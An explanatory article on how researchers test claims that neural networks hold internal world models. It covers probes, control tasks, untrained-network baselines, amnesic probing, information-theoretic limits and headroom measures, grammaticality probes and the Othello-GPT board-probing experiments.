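# Invariance and intervention tests for claiming that a model holds an internal world model

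## What it means for a network to hold a world model, and how the claim is tested

In a neural network, a world model is an internal representation of the state of some domain, such as the position on a game board or the layout of a city, that the network uses to compute its output. The term is most contentious when applied to networks that nobody designed to contain one. Language models train mainly to predict the next word or word fragment, and some smaller networks train only to predict the next move in written records of games. Researchers have nevertheless reported finding representations of Othello boards, chess positions and real-world geography inside such networks. Sceptics answer that a network can predict well by mimicking surface patterns in its training data.

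Part of the dispute is about what "world model" means. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, note that the term has no universally accepted definition. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, report heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about, and they offer a definition that can be checked by experiment. The experiments rely on reading the numbers inside a network and changing them.

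### What a transformer computes

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the design behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or moves in a game. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer an attention step brings information from earlier tokens into the vector of the current one. A small network, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, then transforms each token's vector separately. Neither step overwrites the vector. Both add to it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out in two equations (leaving aside some rescaling):

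$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ stands for the vectors after layer $\ell$. The vector at any layer therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Each layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output to it. After the last layer, the network converts the final token's vector into a score for each possible next token. The intermediate numbers a network computes are called activations. They change with every input, unlike the weights, which stay fixed once training ends.

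A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train, separately from the network, to predict some property from the activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations at one layer, label each input with the property, fit the probe on part of the data and score it on the rest. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations, so it succeeds only where the property is easy to read off. Even a successful linear probe doesn't show that the network uses the property. Barez and colleagues point out that activations can contain information that no later layer uses, such as leftovers from earlier processing. A probe can also detect something that only correlates with its target, as word frequency does with part of speech.

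To find out whether a network uses what a probe reads, researchers intervene: they edit the activations during a run and watch the output. One kind of edit erases. If $w$ is the direction that a linear probe reads, then

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

removes the part of the activation that lies along $w$, and the probe can no longer tell one input from another. Other edits write something in. Researchers may add a multiple of a chosen direction, or copy in activations from a run on a different input, which is known as activation patching. The results need care in both directions. An output that survives erasure may do so because the network holds a second copy of the information elsewhere, and an output that changes may have changed because the edit disturbed some other property.

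### The definition of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg

As an invented example, a walker starts in room 1 of a four-room corridor. Each step is L (one room left) or R (one room right). L is illegal in room 1 and R is illegal in room 4, because the corridor ends there. A transformer reads the steps so far, all legal, and predicts which steps are legal next. The claim to test is that the transformer holds a model of where the walker is.

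Li and colleagues start from a world $W$, an observation function $\alpha$ that turns the world into input data $X$, and a network $f$ that turns the input into an output $Y$. They cut the network at some layer, so that $f = f_2 \circ f_1$: the first part computes the activations $Z$ at the cut, and the second part computes the output from those activations. $Z$ contains a world model $M$ if there are two functions, $\varphi_1$ from $W$ to $M$ and $g$ from $Z$ to $M$, such that

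$$\varphi_1 = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$$

On the right-hand side, we observe the world, run the network up to the cut and apply $g$, in practice a probe, to the activations. The left-hand side maps the world directly to a simplified description of it. The two sides have to agree, at least to a good approximation.

Their standard example is a 2017 network that Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons turned out to track whether the review was favourable.

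| Symbol | Corridor | Review network |
|---|---|---|
| $W$, the world | the walker and the rooms | people writing reviews |
| $X$, the input | the steps so far | the text so far |
| $Z$, the activations | the vectors at one layer | the values of the neurons |
| $M$, the model | the room number | the writer's sentiment |
| $g$, the reading | a linear probe | the value of one neuron |
| $Y$, the output | which steps are legal | the next character |

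Both $\varphi_1$ and $g$ must come from classes of simple functions chosen in advance. Without that restriction, every network would meet the definition, since one could pick any $g$ and call its output $M$. An elaborate $g$ would also compute $M$ itself, so its success would show that the input held enough information to reconstruct $M$ and that the network had preserved it, which is largely a fact about the input. For $\varphi_1$, "simple" often has to mean that a person can understand it and apply it as a label, a standard that Li and colleagues admit is somewhat vague.

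Good performance is not enough to show that a network holds a world model. A program could produce every next position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and Li and colleagues think it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. A network may also combine a partial model with miscellaneous rules of thumb, so finding a model does not mean that it explains everything the network does. This is one reason to allow approximate agreement and to treat it as evidence of a partial explanation.

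Further conditions weed out trivial cases. A world model counts as **learned** if no function as simple as $g$ reads it directly from the input. The corridor fails this condition outright, because

$$\text{room} = 1 + (\text{number of R}) - (\text{number of L})$$

and a linear probe on the raw steps is already perfect. A perfect probe on the activations would then be no evidence that the network had worked anything out. It would not be evidence against the claim either. The network may well compute the room and depend on it, but the reading cannot settle the matter.

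The final room is harder to predict from the raw steps if the walker can bump into the end walls, so that L in room 1 leaves it in room 1. The network then has to predict which steps would change the room, and order matters. From room 1, LR ends in room 2 and RL ends in room 1. No weighted sum of the raw steps can be right about every two-step walk. LR and RL together contain the same letters in the same positions as LL and RR together, so a weighted sum must give both pairs the same total, but the final rooms add up to 3 for LR and RL and 4 for LL and RR. Even so, the best linear fit is off by only a quarter of a room on each of the four walks, so rounding to the nearest room gets them all right. With three steps, the best fit is off by half a room on four of the eight walks, and rounding no longer settles them. How well the raw input alone predicts the room therefore has to be measured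 for each task.

Structure that a network seems to have learned may already be present in its data. Word co-occurrence counts, for example, contain relations such as the one between countries and their capitals in roughly linear form. Li and colleagues warn that the geography inside language models may have come from such statistics and may not be learned in their sense. They also cite a theorem by Floris Takens, which shows that, under mild conditions, putting $2n + 1$ successive single-number measurements of a smooth $n$-dimensional system side by side gives a faithful, if distorted, copy of the whole system. A network trained on such a series could seem to have discovered hidden dimensions that were already in the data. When the input and the activations differ greatly in size, a linear probe has far more weights to adjust on one than on the other. In that case, Li and colleagues suggest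 replacing $f_1$ with a random function whose outputs are the same size and checking whether a probe can still find $M$.

The output $Y$ can also reveal the world model, so a model is called **emergent** only if no comparably simple function can compute it from $Y$. (Here the word does not refer to abilities that appear suddenly during training.) A network trained to classify sentiment almost has to contain information about sentiment, so finding it there is unsurprising. In the corridor, a correct list of legal steps identifies rooms 1 and 4 but is the same for rooms 2 and 3, so the four-room model is emergent. A coarser model with only the values "left end", "middle" and "right end" is not, because the list of legal steps determines which value is correct.

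Passing both conditions leaves open whether the rest of the network does anything with $M$. The activations might consist of two parts, with the model in one and everything that $f_2$ reads in the other. A model is causally complete if $M$ alone determines the output, that is, if some function $\varphi_2$ satisfies $\varphi_2 \circ g = f_2$. This is possible in the corridor, where the room fixes which steps are legal. For anything as large as ChatGPT the authors think it unlikely, and their weaker condition, a **causal** world model, concerns only some aspect $A$ of the output. If $q$ extracts that aspect from $Y$, the requirement is

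$$q \circ f_2 = \varphi_2 \circ g$$

with an aspect that varies from one input to another. The review network meets it. When Radford and his colleagues fixed the sentiment neuron at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, positive continuations. The neuron does not determine the next character, but it does govern the tone.

Finally, a **local** world model satisfies the equations only for a subset of world states. A language model might track the contents of a few containers in one style of story but track nothing comparable in other text. Li and colleagues suspect that this is the most anyone can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

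### Representing a state and simulating actions

This definition does not require a network to work out what an action would do, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. Other definitions are stricter. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) reserves the term for an internal simulator, which includes a hidden state and the way that state changes when an agent acts. Gupta and Pruthi also include the rules governing how states change. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) distinguishes between a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next, a representation, which compresses observations into usable variables, and a causal model, which specifies the mechanisms through which an intervention on the world would take effect.

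In the corridor, a network can meet the weaker claim, that it represents the room, by counting the steps afresh each time and comparing the total with the two ends. To meet the stronger claim, that it simulates the corridor, it would have to start from "room 2", apply an R that is not in the input, and arrive at "room 3", for example to judge whether two more steps to the right would be legal. A probe could read the current room perfectly from either kind of network, so its accuracy does not show whether a network simulates.

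A network with a world model, even one that includes simulation, may still be unable to build a new one. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (Wu, 2026) imagines two systems that have the same correct map of six places and the same route-finding procedure, so they agree on every question about the map. When given reports about a new arrangement of passages, one draws a new map and the other keeps the old one. Questions about the old map could not have revealed this difference. In Wu's terms, evidence that Othello-GPT, a network trained on Othello games, represents and uses the board is evidence about using a map. It does not show whether the network could make another.

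Gupta and Pruthi argue that state-tracking also falls short of understanding. They borrow Douglas Hofstadter's example of a computer, built from dominoes, that tests whether a number is prime. Suppose the input is 641 and a certain domino never falls. With a complete record of the dominoes, we could explain this by saying that none of its neighbours fell, but the informative explanation is that 641 is prime.

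### Harding's three criteria

Philosophers of cognitive science have their own conditions for saying that part of a system represents something. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turns each of three widely endorsed conditions into an experiment on activations.

*Information* requires the activations to carry information about the property, and a successful probe shows that they do. If $P$ is the property and $h$ the activation, the information they share is $I(P;h) = H(P) - H(P \mid h)$, where $H$ measures uncertainty. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss is at least $H(P \mid h)$, the uncertainty about $P$ that remains once $h$ is known, so the shared information is at least $H(P)$ minus that loss. For example, four equally likely rooms amount to 2 bits of uncertainty, so a probe with an expected loss of half a bit shows that the activations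 hold at least 1.5 bits about the room.

*Use* requires that the network draw on that information for its task. To test this, researchers reduce the information, as measured by every plausible probe for the property, while leaving other properties alone. They then check whether the output gets worse "in an expected way". Harding explains this condition with a network that has to continue "the man with the children". Before the edit, it gives "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1%. If erasing grammatical number brings both to 50%, the network was using number. If the edit instead produces 99% for "was" and 1% for "were", the output may have become worse, but the network still prefers the singular, so the result is not evidence that it was using number.

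*Misrepresentation* requires that the activations can represent the property incorrectly. Suppose the language model BERT rejects "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that its activations represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher edits the activations until probes read "noun". If BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical, the result supports the explanation. Similarly, after a long walk in the corridor, the network might wrongly list R as legal when the walker is in room 4 but the probe reads room 3. If setting the activations to room 4 removes the error, the wrong room number explains it.

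*Use* is close to the causal condition of Li and colleagues, but the two schemes otherwise differ. None of Harding's criteria excludes a property that anyone could read from the input, so the room in the original corridor could satisfy all three without being learned. Li and colleagues do not require that correcting the model corrects the output. Harding treats the criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation, with evidence that comes in degrees, rather than as a strict definition. That seems right, since no experiment can try every plausible probe or check every other property that an edit might disturb.

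### Three kinds of test

Experimenters test for a world model in three ways. The simplest is to use a probe to read the state from the activations and compare its score with a floor, which is the score a predictor reaches from simple features of the input without the network's computation. This comparison is how they check the learned condition in practice. In the original corridor the floor is 100%, so the test can't show anything. In the version with bumps, the floor drops as the walks get longer, which leaves room for a probe on the activations to do better. Researchers guard against over-powerful probes separately, for instance with control tasks, in which the probe has to learn arbitrary labels.

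An invariance test checks whether the representation stays the same when the wording, format or language changes but the state does not. Suppose the training data contain some walks written in the letters L and R and others in W and E, for west and east. A probe fitted on the first notation should also read the correct room from walks in the second. If its accuracy drops to chance, the network may keep a separate count for each notation, or the probe may have relied on traces of the letters. Probe transfer more generally means scoring a probe on a kind of data absent from its training data, such as walks of thirty steps after training on walks of ten. A held-out group test leaves a whole group out of the probe's training data. For example, one could fit a linear probe without any walk that ends in room 3, then check whether it places those walks between rooms 2 and 4.

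Generalisation matters because, as Harding observes, it is a sign that a correlation holds for a single reason and not by coincidence. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data is a weak check of this, and transfer is a much stricter one. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) includes a similar requirement in its account of understanding, in which an internal model must track real regularities, be coupled to its target by stable "bridge principles", and support reliable prediction. Failure to transfer does not refute every claim that a network holds a world model, because a local model may still be good within its range. The failure then shows where that range ends.

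Intervention tests are the most direct, but they are easy to misread. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, take a representation to have a causal role when changing it alters the network's behaviour systematically and predictably. Researchers therefore have to make the prediction before the edit. Suppose a probe has found a direction $u$ in the corridor network along which each room lies one unit further than the last. The walker is in room 2, where both steps are legal. Adding $2u$ moves the representation to room 4, and R should disappear from the output while L stays. If L also disappears, the edit has poor selectivity because it has changed more than the room.

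Adding only $u$ moves the representation to room 3, where the same two steps are legal, so the output should not change. An unchanged output therefore doesn't mean the edit failed, but it is weak support for a world model, because an edit that did nothing would give the same result. Appending a real R to the input after the edit might separate the two cases. If the network continues from the edited state, the walker is now in room 4 and the network should drop R from its output, whereas without the edit the walker would be in room 3 and R would still be legal.

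A transformer complicates this because it can recount the steps from the original tokens when it processes the new one. Even if R stays on the list, the network may have used the room number for the earlier prediction. Li and colleagues describe a related difficulty with Othello-GPT. They edited only the last token's vector, so the vectors of earlier tokens still carried information about the true board, which could reach later layers. Editing a single layer had some effect, but repeating the edit across several layers worked better.

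## Why reading grammar out of a network proves little

Researchers looked for grammar inside networks before they looked for game boards. Around 2018, two of the leading language models were ELMo, which processes a sentence word by word in both directions, and BERT, a transformer trained to fill in hidden words. Probes could predict parts of speech and sentence structure from the models' activations with high accuracy. Researchers argued until about 2022 over what those scores meant, and the argument produced many of the checks that probing studies still use.

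Part-of-speech tagging was the standard case. The probe receives the vector for one word and classifies the word as a noun, a verb or something else. Some words need context, such as "love", which is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love dogs". But most words nearly always have the same tag, so a probe that only identifies the word will usually be right.

### Control tasks

A probe trains on thousands of labelled examples, so it may learn the tagging itself and owe little to the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this ability with a second task that contains no grammar. They drew a random tag for every distinct word and kept it wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might count as a preposition throughout, and "ran" as a numeral. A probe can learn such labels only by identifying each word and memorising its tag, and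 it has to guess for any word absent from its training data. They then defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, choosing among 45 tags, scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a gap (called selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, because it could memorise almost any labelling. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points and lowered accuracy on the real tags by a tenth of a point. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain probes, didn't help. On a harder task, finding the word that each word in a sentence depends on, the probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

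Selectivity has its own problems. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020), Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues objected that a control task with one tag per word has no ambiguity, so a lookup table solves it as well as any method can. Selectivity therefore penalises a probe for memorising words, although knowing a language partly means remembering words. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reported a probe that looked unselective because it reached 74.48% on a control task, but other tests suggested the opposite. The random tag depends only on the word, so the control score also rises when the word is easy to identify from the activations.

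Later studies designed their controls around what their probes could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) gives each position in a chain of reasoning its own random label, because position alone predicted much of the outcome. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. In its parity task, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2% and the real ones at least 99.97%, a much wider gap than probes for grammar have shown.

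In *Latent Causal Probing*, Jin and Rinard (2024) use altered rules instead of random labels as a control. They trained a transformer on programs that steer a robot around a grid. They then trained one probe to predict the robot's true intermediate positions and another to predict the positions that would follow if the commands had different meanings. If the altered rules are no harder for a probe to learn, any advantage for the true ones must come from the transformer. They point out that this control is hard to apply to parts of speech, because it's unclear what English text would look like if "dog" were not a noun.

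### Untrained networks

A simpler check is to probe a network whose weights are still random. In 2018 Kelly Zhang and Samuel Bowman found that probes could identify parts of speech almost as accurately from untrained recurrent networks as from trained ones. Hewitt and Liang repeated the comparison by passing ELMo's context-independent word vectors through a recurrent network with random weights. The figures below are for their simplest probes, in per cent and percentage points.

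| Activations | Part-of-speech accuracy | Part-of-speech selectivity | Dependency accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 79.9 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 89.7 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 84.5 |

A random network scrambles its input but loses little of it. The vector for each word still identifies the word and carries some information about its neighbours, and a probe can learn to predict grammatical labels from that. On accuracy alone, the second layer of ELMo beats random mixing by only 0.3 points, though its higher selectivity suggests that probes rely less on word identity there. When Zhang and Bowman gave the probes less training data, trained networks clearly outperformed untrained ones. Probing for dependencies also separates the two, presumably because a word's identity is less useful for predicting where it attaches.

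The baseline still contains some learned information. Only the part of the network that combines words was untrained, and the word vectors fed into it came from ELMo.

### Properties the task doesn't need

Even information that a network acquired in training may be irrelevant to what it does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) designed such a case. Their networks had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From 392,702 training pairs, they kept the 69,652 in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense never varied and could not help with the task.

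After training, they probed the networks' sentence vectors for tense, using sentences in both tenses, with no target verb appearing in both the training and test data. The probe scored 82.8% on a recurrent network that averages over the words of a sentence, and 82.9% on the same network trained on an equally large sample of mixed tenses. Guessing would score 50%.

Much of this information came from the static word embeddings the networks started from, which assign each word one fixed vector based on the words it occurs with. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead and trained on the full data, accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The remaining accuracy still did not depend on whether the task required tense. With random starting vectors, accuracy was 63.1% after past-tense training and 63.8% after mixed training.

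They then built an artificial version in which a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*. They inserted the letter *c* at random into half the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still tell, well above chance, whether a string contained a *c*, and it was more accurate when the network had larger vectors. Training had not penalised the network for keeping this information. These networks were small and none was a transformer, but the experiments suggest that a probe score is weak evidence that a network uses the information the probe finds.

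### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether BERT uses a property by erasing it from BERT's vectors and checking how the word predictions changed. They repeated the erasure described in the previous section, each time training a new linear probe on what was left, until a new probe did no better than always guessing the most common label. BERT's output layer then predicted the word from the edited vector.

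An edit of this size can do damage for reasons unconnected with the property. As one control, Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of directions at random. As another, they supplied the correct label alongside the edited vector and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to account for the damage. With the word itself visible in the input, BERT originally gets about 94% right. The other results, in per cent except for the number of directions, were:

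| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasing | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Phrase ends | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

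Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from erasure. A probe identified phrase starts with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing, but erasing that information did no harm.

The row for dependency labels is the most dramatic but the least informative. The edit removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and almost any removal on that scale would wreck the predictions. Supplying the labels again brought accuracy back only to 73.8%. The evidence for coarse parts of speech is much stronger. Erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with about 4 for random removal, and accuracy recovered fully once BERT had the labels back. When Elazar and colleagues hid a word and erased its part of speech, BERT replaced "and", "of" and "a" with "rotate", "say" and "final" in the sentences they inspected. These errors come close to meeting Harding's requirement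 that the output get worse in an expected way.

The harmless erasures are harder to interpret. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT has already used phrase boundaries by the last layer, and when the word was masked, erasing them from middle layers did reduce accuracy. Their method also removes only what a linear probe can find. After an erasure in an early layer, probes could often detect the property again in later layers. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (Davies, Jiang and Zhai, 2023) attributes this recovery to a nonlinear copy that the erasure missed. It proposes using a probe of any architecture to find a small change to the activations that changes the probe's prediction. Because this edit gives the property a new value rather than deleting it as amnesic probing does, the experimenter can predict a particular new output.

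### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues questioned the aim of probing itself. If the aim is to find out how much information activations contain about grammar, the answer is known in advance. Let $S$ be a sentence and $T$ its grammatical labels. Processing a sentence cannot add information about it, and if no two sentences produce the same activations, one could in principle work backwards from the activations to the sentence. Hence

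$$I(T;S) \;\ge\; I(T;\mathrm{BERT}(S)) \;\ge\; I\big(T;\mathrm{BERT}^{-1}(\mathrm{BERT}(S))\big) = I(T;S)$$

BERT's activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so would an encrypted copy of the sentence. If the purpose of a probe is to measure this information, there is no reason to prefer a weak probe, because the most accurate probe gives the closest estimate.

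Researchers can still measure how much information context adds to the word alone. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a set of static word embeddings, in eleven languages. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech is 3.61 bits. Their best probe reduced this to 0.39 bits with fastText and 0.23 with BERT, a gain of 4.4% of the total. For part of speech, BERT did better in only five of the languages, by at most 9%. For dependency labels, it did better in all eleven, by at most 12%.

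In theory the gain from context can never be negative, because BERT's vector also identifies the word. But the estimate for parts of speech was negative in six languages, because the probes had too little data to extract from BERT's vectors what they could read easily from fastText's. So two representations with the same information can differ in how easy it is to extract. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that research should concentrate on this ease of extraction, which they leave others to define. Ease of extraction matters for a world model because later layers also have to read the state, and they can do only a limited amount of computation. Li and colleagues' requirement that the reading function be simple serves the same purpose.

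In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how easily labels can be read from activations by counting the bits needed to send both the labels and the probe that predicts them. The message is short when the labels are easy to read and long when the probe has to memorise them. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) argued that the rival controls differed less than they seemed to, since randomising the labels and randomising the representation are equivalent.

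### Floor, ceiling and headroom

These criticisms give a lower and an upper reference point for a probe's score. Static embeddings show how well a probe can do with simple features of the input, and the information-theoretic argument limits how well it can do with everything in the input. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) places the probe's score between the two.

Let $T$ be the quantity to predict, $I$ the full input, and $O$ the part of the input that a researcher counts as readily available. Garg scores predictions by $R^2$, the share of the variation in $T$ that they explain. The best possible predictions from $O$ and from $I$ score

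$$\rho_O^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \rho_I^2 = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

The value for $O$ is the floor, and a probe that scores no higher gives no evidence of anything beyond $O$. The value for $I$ is the ceiling. Since the network computes its activations from $I$, no probe on them can do better. Only the gap between floor and ceiling, the headroom, can count as evidence, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

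$$U = \frac{R^2 - \rho_O^2}{\rho_I^2 - \rho_O^2}$$

For categories such as tags, accuracy replaces $R^2$. As a rough illustration, we can compute $U$ from Hewitt and Liang's accuracies for ELMo's first layer, with their untrained network as the floor and 100% as the ceiling. For parts of speech, $U$ is $(97.2 - 96.3)/(100 - 96.3)$, or 0.24. For dependencies, it is $(89.7 - 79.9)/(100 - 79.9)$, or 0.49. The dependency task therefore gives better evidence of learning, even though its raw accuracy is lower.

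Garg tested the method where both ends of the scale are known exactly. A meta-analysis combines several studies of one effect into a single estimate. Study $i$ reports a result $x_i$ and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, the noise due to its limited sample. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance $\tau^2$ that nobody reports. A good estimate weights each study by $1/(\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2)$. Garg trained small transformers to estimate the overall effect from the results and sampling variances, then probed them for the logarithm of the total weight,

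$$T = \log \sum_i \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

To represent $T$ accurately, a transformer has to infer $\tau^2$ from the spread of the results. The floor is therefore the best prediction from the sampling variances alone.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling noise outweighed the differences between studies. In the largest transformer the probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40, and across all but the smallest the prediction error rose 12 to 15 times. It looks as though the representation broke down on unfamiliar data. But the ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47, while the floor had risen only from 0.01 to 0.09:

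$$U_{\text{before}} = \frac{0.64 - 0.01}{0.82 - 0.01} \approx 0.78, \qquad U_{\text{after}} = \frac{0.40 - 0.09}{0.47 - 0.09} \approx 0.82$$

The probe recovered about the same share of the recoverable information about $\tau^2$, but the results in the noisier data contained less of that information. Subtracting the floor without dividing by the headroom would have hidden the similarity in shares. The gain from conditional probing, a related method that measures what activations add to a baseline, fell from 0.58 to 0.31.

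Headroom can also disappear because the floor rises. If sampling noise is so large that $\tau^2$ hardly affects the weights, the sampling variances alone predict $T$. The floor then equals the ceiling, as it does in the corridor without bumps.

The transformers coped less well with the new data even though $U$ stayed steady. Their error went from within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knows $\tau^2$ to more than twice that error. Some of the decline was unavoidable because $\tau^2$ had become harder to infer, but Garg did not compute the best error possible without knowing $\tau^2$. For real language models the ceiling is usually unknown as well, and underestimating it inflates $U$. The choice of $O$ also matters, so Garg recommends fixing it before looking at the scores. Using floors computed from the input text or moves, Garg finds that some published claims about Othello boards,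 places and true statements hold up and that surface features largely explain others.

### Grammaticality across phenomena

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, returned to grammar with a probe that has much less room to learn the task itself. They tested whether activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters. Their probe is a single direction, the average activation for grammatical sentences minus the average for ungrammatical ones.

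The main evidence comes from probe transfer. Li and Kim took 40 datasets, each built around one kind of error, fitted a probe on one and tested it on all the others. For example, a probe fitted on the use of words like "ever" had to detect verb agreement errors. A probe succeeded if it beat probes fitted on shuffled labels by a significant margin of at least 5 percentage points. When probes read from the last token of the sentence, the success rate ranged from 8% of pairings in the smallest model to 94% in Llama-3.1-8B. Leaving out pairings that shared a grammatical phenomenon lowered the rate by only 2.2 points on average. Memorised words or sentence patterns would be unlikely to transfer so widely.

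Li and Kim also checked where in the sentence the signal appears. In "These dogs likes to jump", nothing is wrong before "likes". Probes detected the error at the token where it occurs but not at the token before it.

The direction might instead track how probable a sentence is, since ungrammatical sentences tend to be improbable. Li and Kim fitted probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, which would mislead any probe that relied on probability. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. The grammaticality probes overlapped somewhat with other properties, such as plausibility, succeeding on 11% of datasets about those properties, compared with 56% of datasets about grammar. Removing the shared direction hardly affected their performance on grammar.

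The signal is broad but fairly weak. In the five models with the strongest results, accuracy on English averaged 67%, compared with 50% for guessing. Li and Kim did not edit the activations either, so nobody has yet shown that these models use the direction when they choose words. In other languages, probes fitted on English worked almost as well as probes fitted on those languages in the two Llama models, but did much worse in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B.

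## Reading and editing the Othello board inside a network

The rules of a board game determine the board after any sequence of moves and the legal moves on any board. Researchers can therefore check both a probe's reading and the effect of an edit against a correct answer, whereas grammar rarely determines exactly what a network should output after an edit. Othello is the game they have studied most in this way.

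Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board. Four discs start in the centre, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and black moves first. A new disc must trap an unbroken line of one or more opposing discs between itself and another disc of its own colour, along a row, column or diagonal. All the trapped discs then change colour. A player with no such move passes, and the game ends when neither side can move, after at most 60 moves.

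Suppose a game opens E3, D3, C4. Black's disc on E3 traps the white disc on E4 and turns it black. White's disc on D3 then traps the black disc on D4 and turns it white, so after two moves, two of the six discs on the board have changed colour. Black's disc on C4 turns the D4 disc black again. Neither D4 nor E4 appears in the list of moves.

### A network trained on lists of moves

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional vectors, on 20 million games of random legal play. Its input is a list of moves, each a token for one of the 60 squares outside the centre. They did not give it the rules, the layout of the squares or the colours of the discs, and trained it only to predict the next move. Because the play was random, there was no strategy to learn, and the best possible prediction gives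 every legal move equal probability.

In games held back from training, the network's most probable move was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues then tested whether the network had memorised games. Every game opens with one of four moves, so they excluded a quarter of all possible games by training a new network on 20 million games that did not open with C5. The error rate rose only to 0.02%. Memorised sequences cannot explain the low error rate, but rules of thumb that use part of the move record could still explain it. Some of the boards may also have been familiar, since different orders of moves can lead to the same board.

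Checking only whether the top move is legal is also a lenient test. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, added up the probability that Othello-GPT assigns to all illegal moves and found that the total grows during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. Garg found that the top move is less reliable after a pass, which the list of moves does not mark. In 1,000 new games, the top move was legal in 99.94% of all positions but in only 98.67% of those that followed a pass.

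### Probing for black and white discs

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each square to classify it as empty, black or white. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 53% of the time. They tried linear probes and nonlinear ones with a single hidden layer, and ran the same probes on an untrained network. The error rates, in per cent, were:

| After layer | Untrained network, nonlinear probe | Othello-GPT, linear probe | Othello-GPT, nonlinear probe |
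|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 25.4 | 20.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 4.8 |
| 4 | 25.8 | 20.6 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 21.1 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 26.2 | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 26.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 4.6 |

The linear probes' error never fell below 20%, only a few points better than the 27 to 29% on the untrained network. The nonlinear probes' error fell to 1.7%.

A nonlinear probe might compute some of the board itself instead of reading it from the activations. The untrained network is a partial check on this. Its activations are a scrambled record of the moves, and adding a hidden layer to the probe barely improved accuracy there, so a probe of this size cannot easily compute the board from scrambled moves. The probe could still compute part of the board if training left the activations in a more convenient form, and this probably happened.

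Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time, and the nonlinear probes' error never fell below 9.4%. That network had far less data and had to predict experts' moves, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered.

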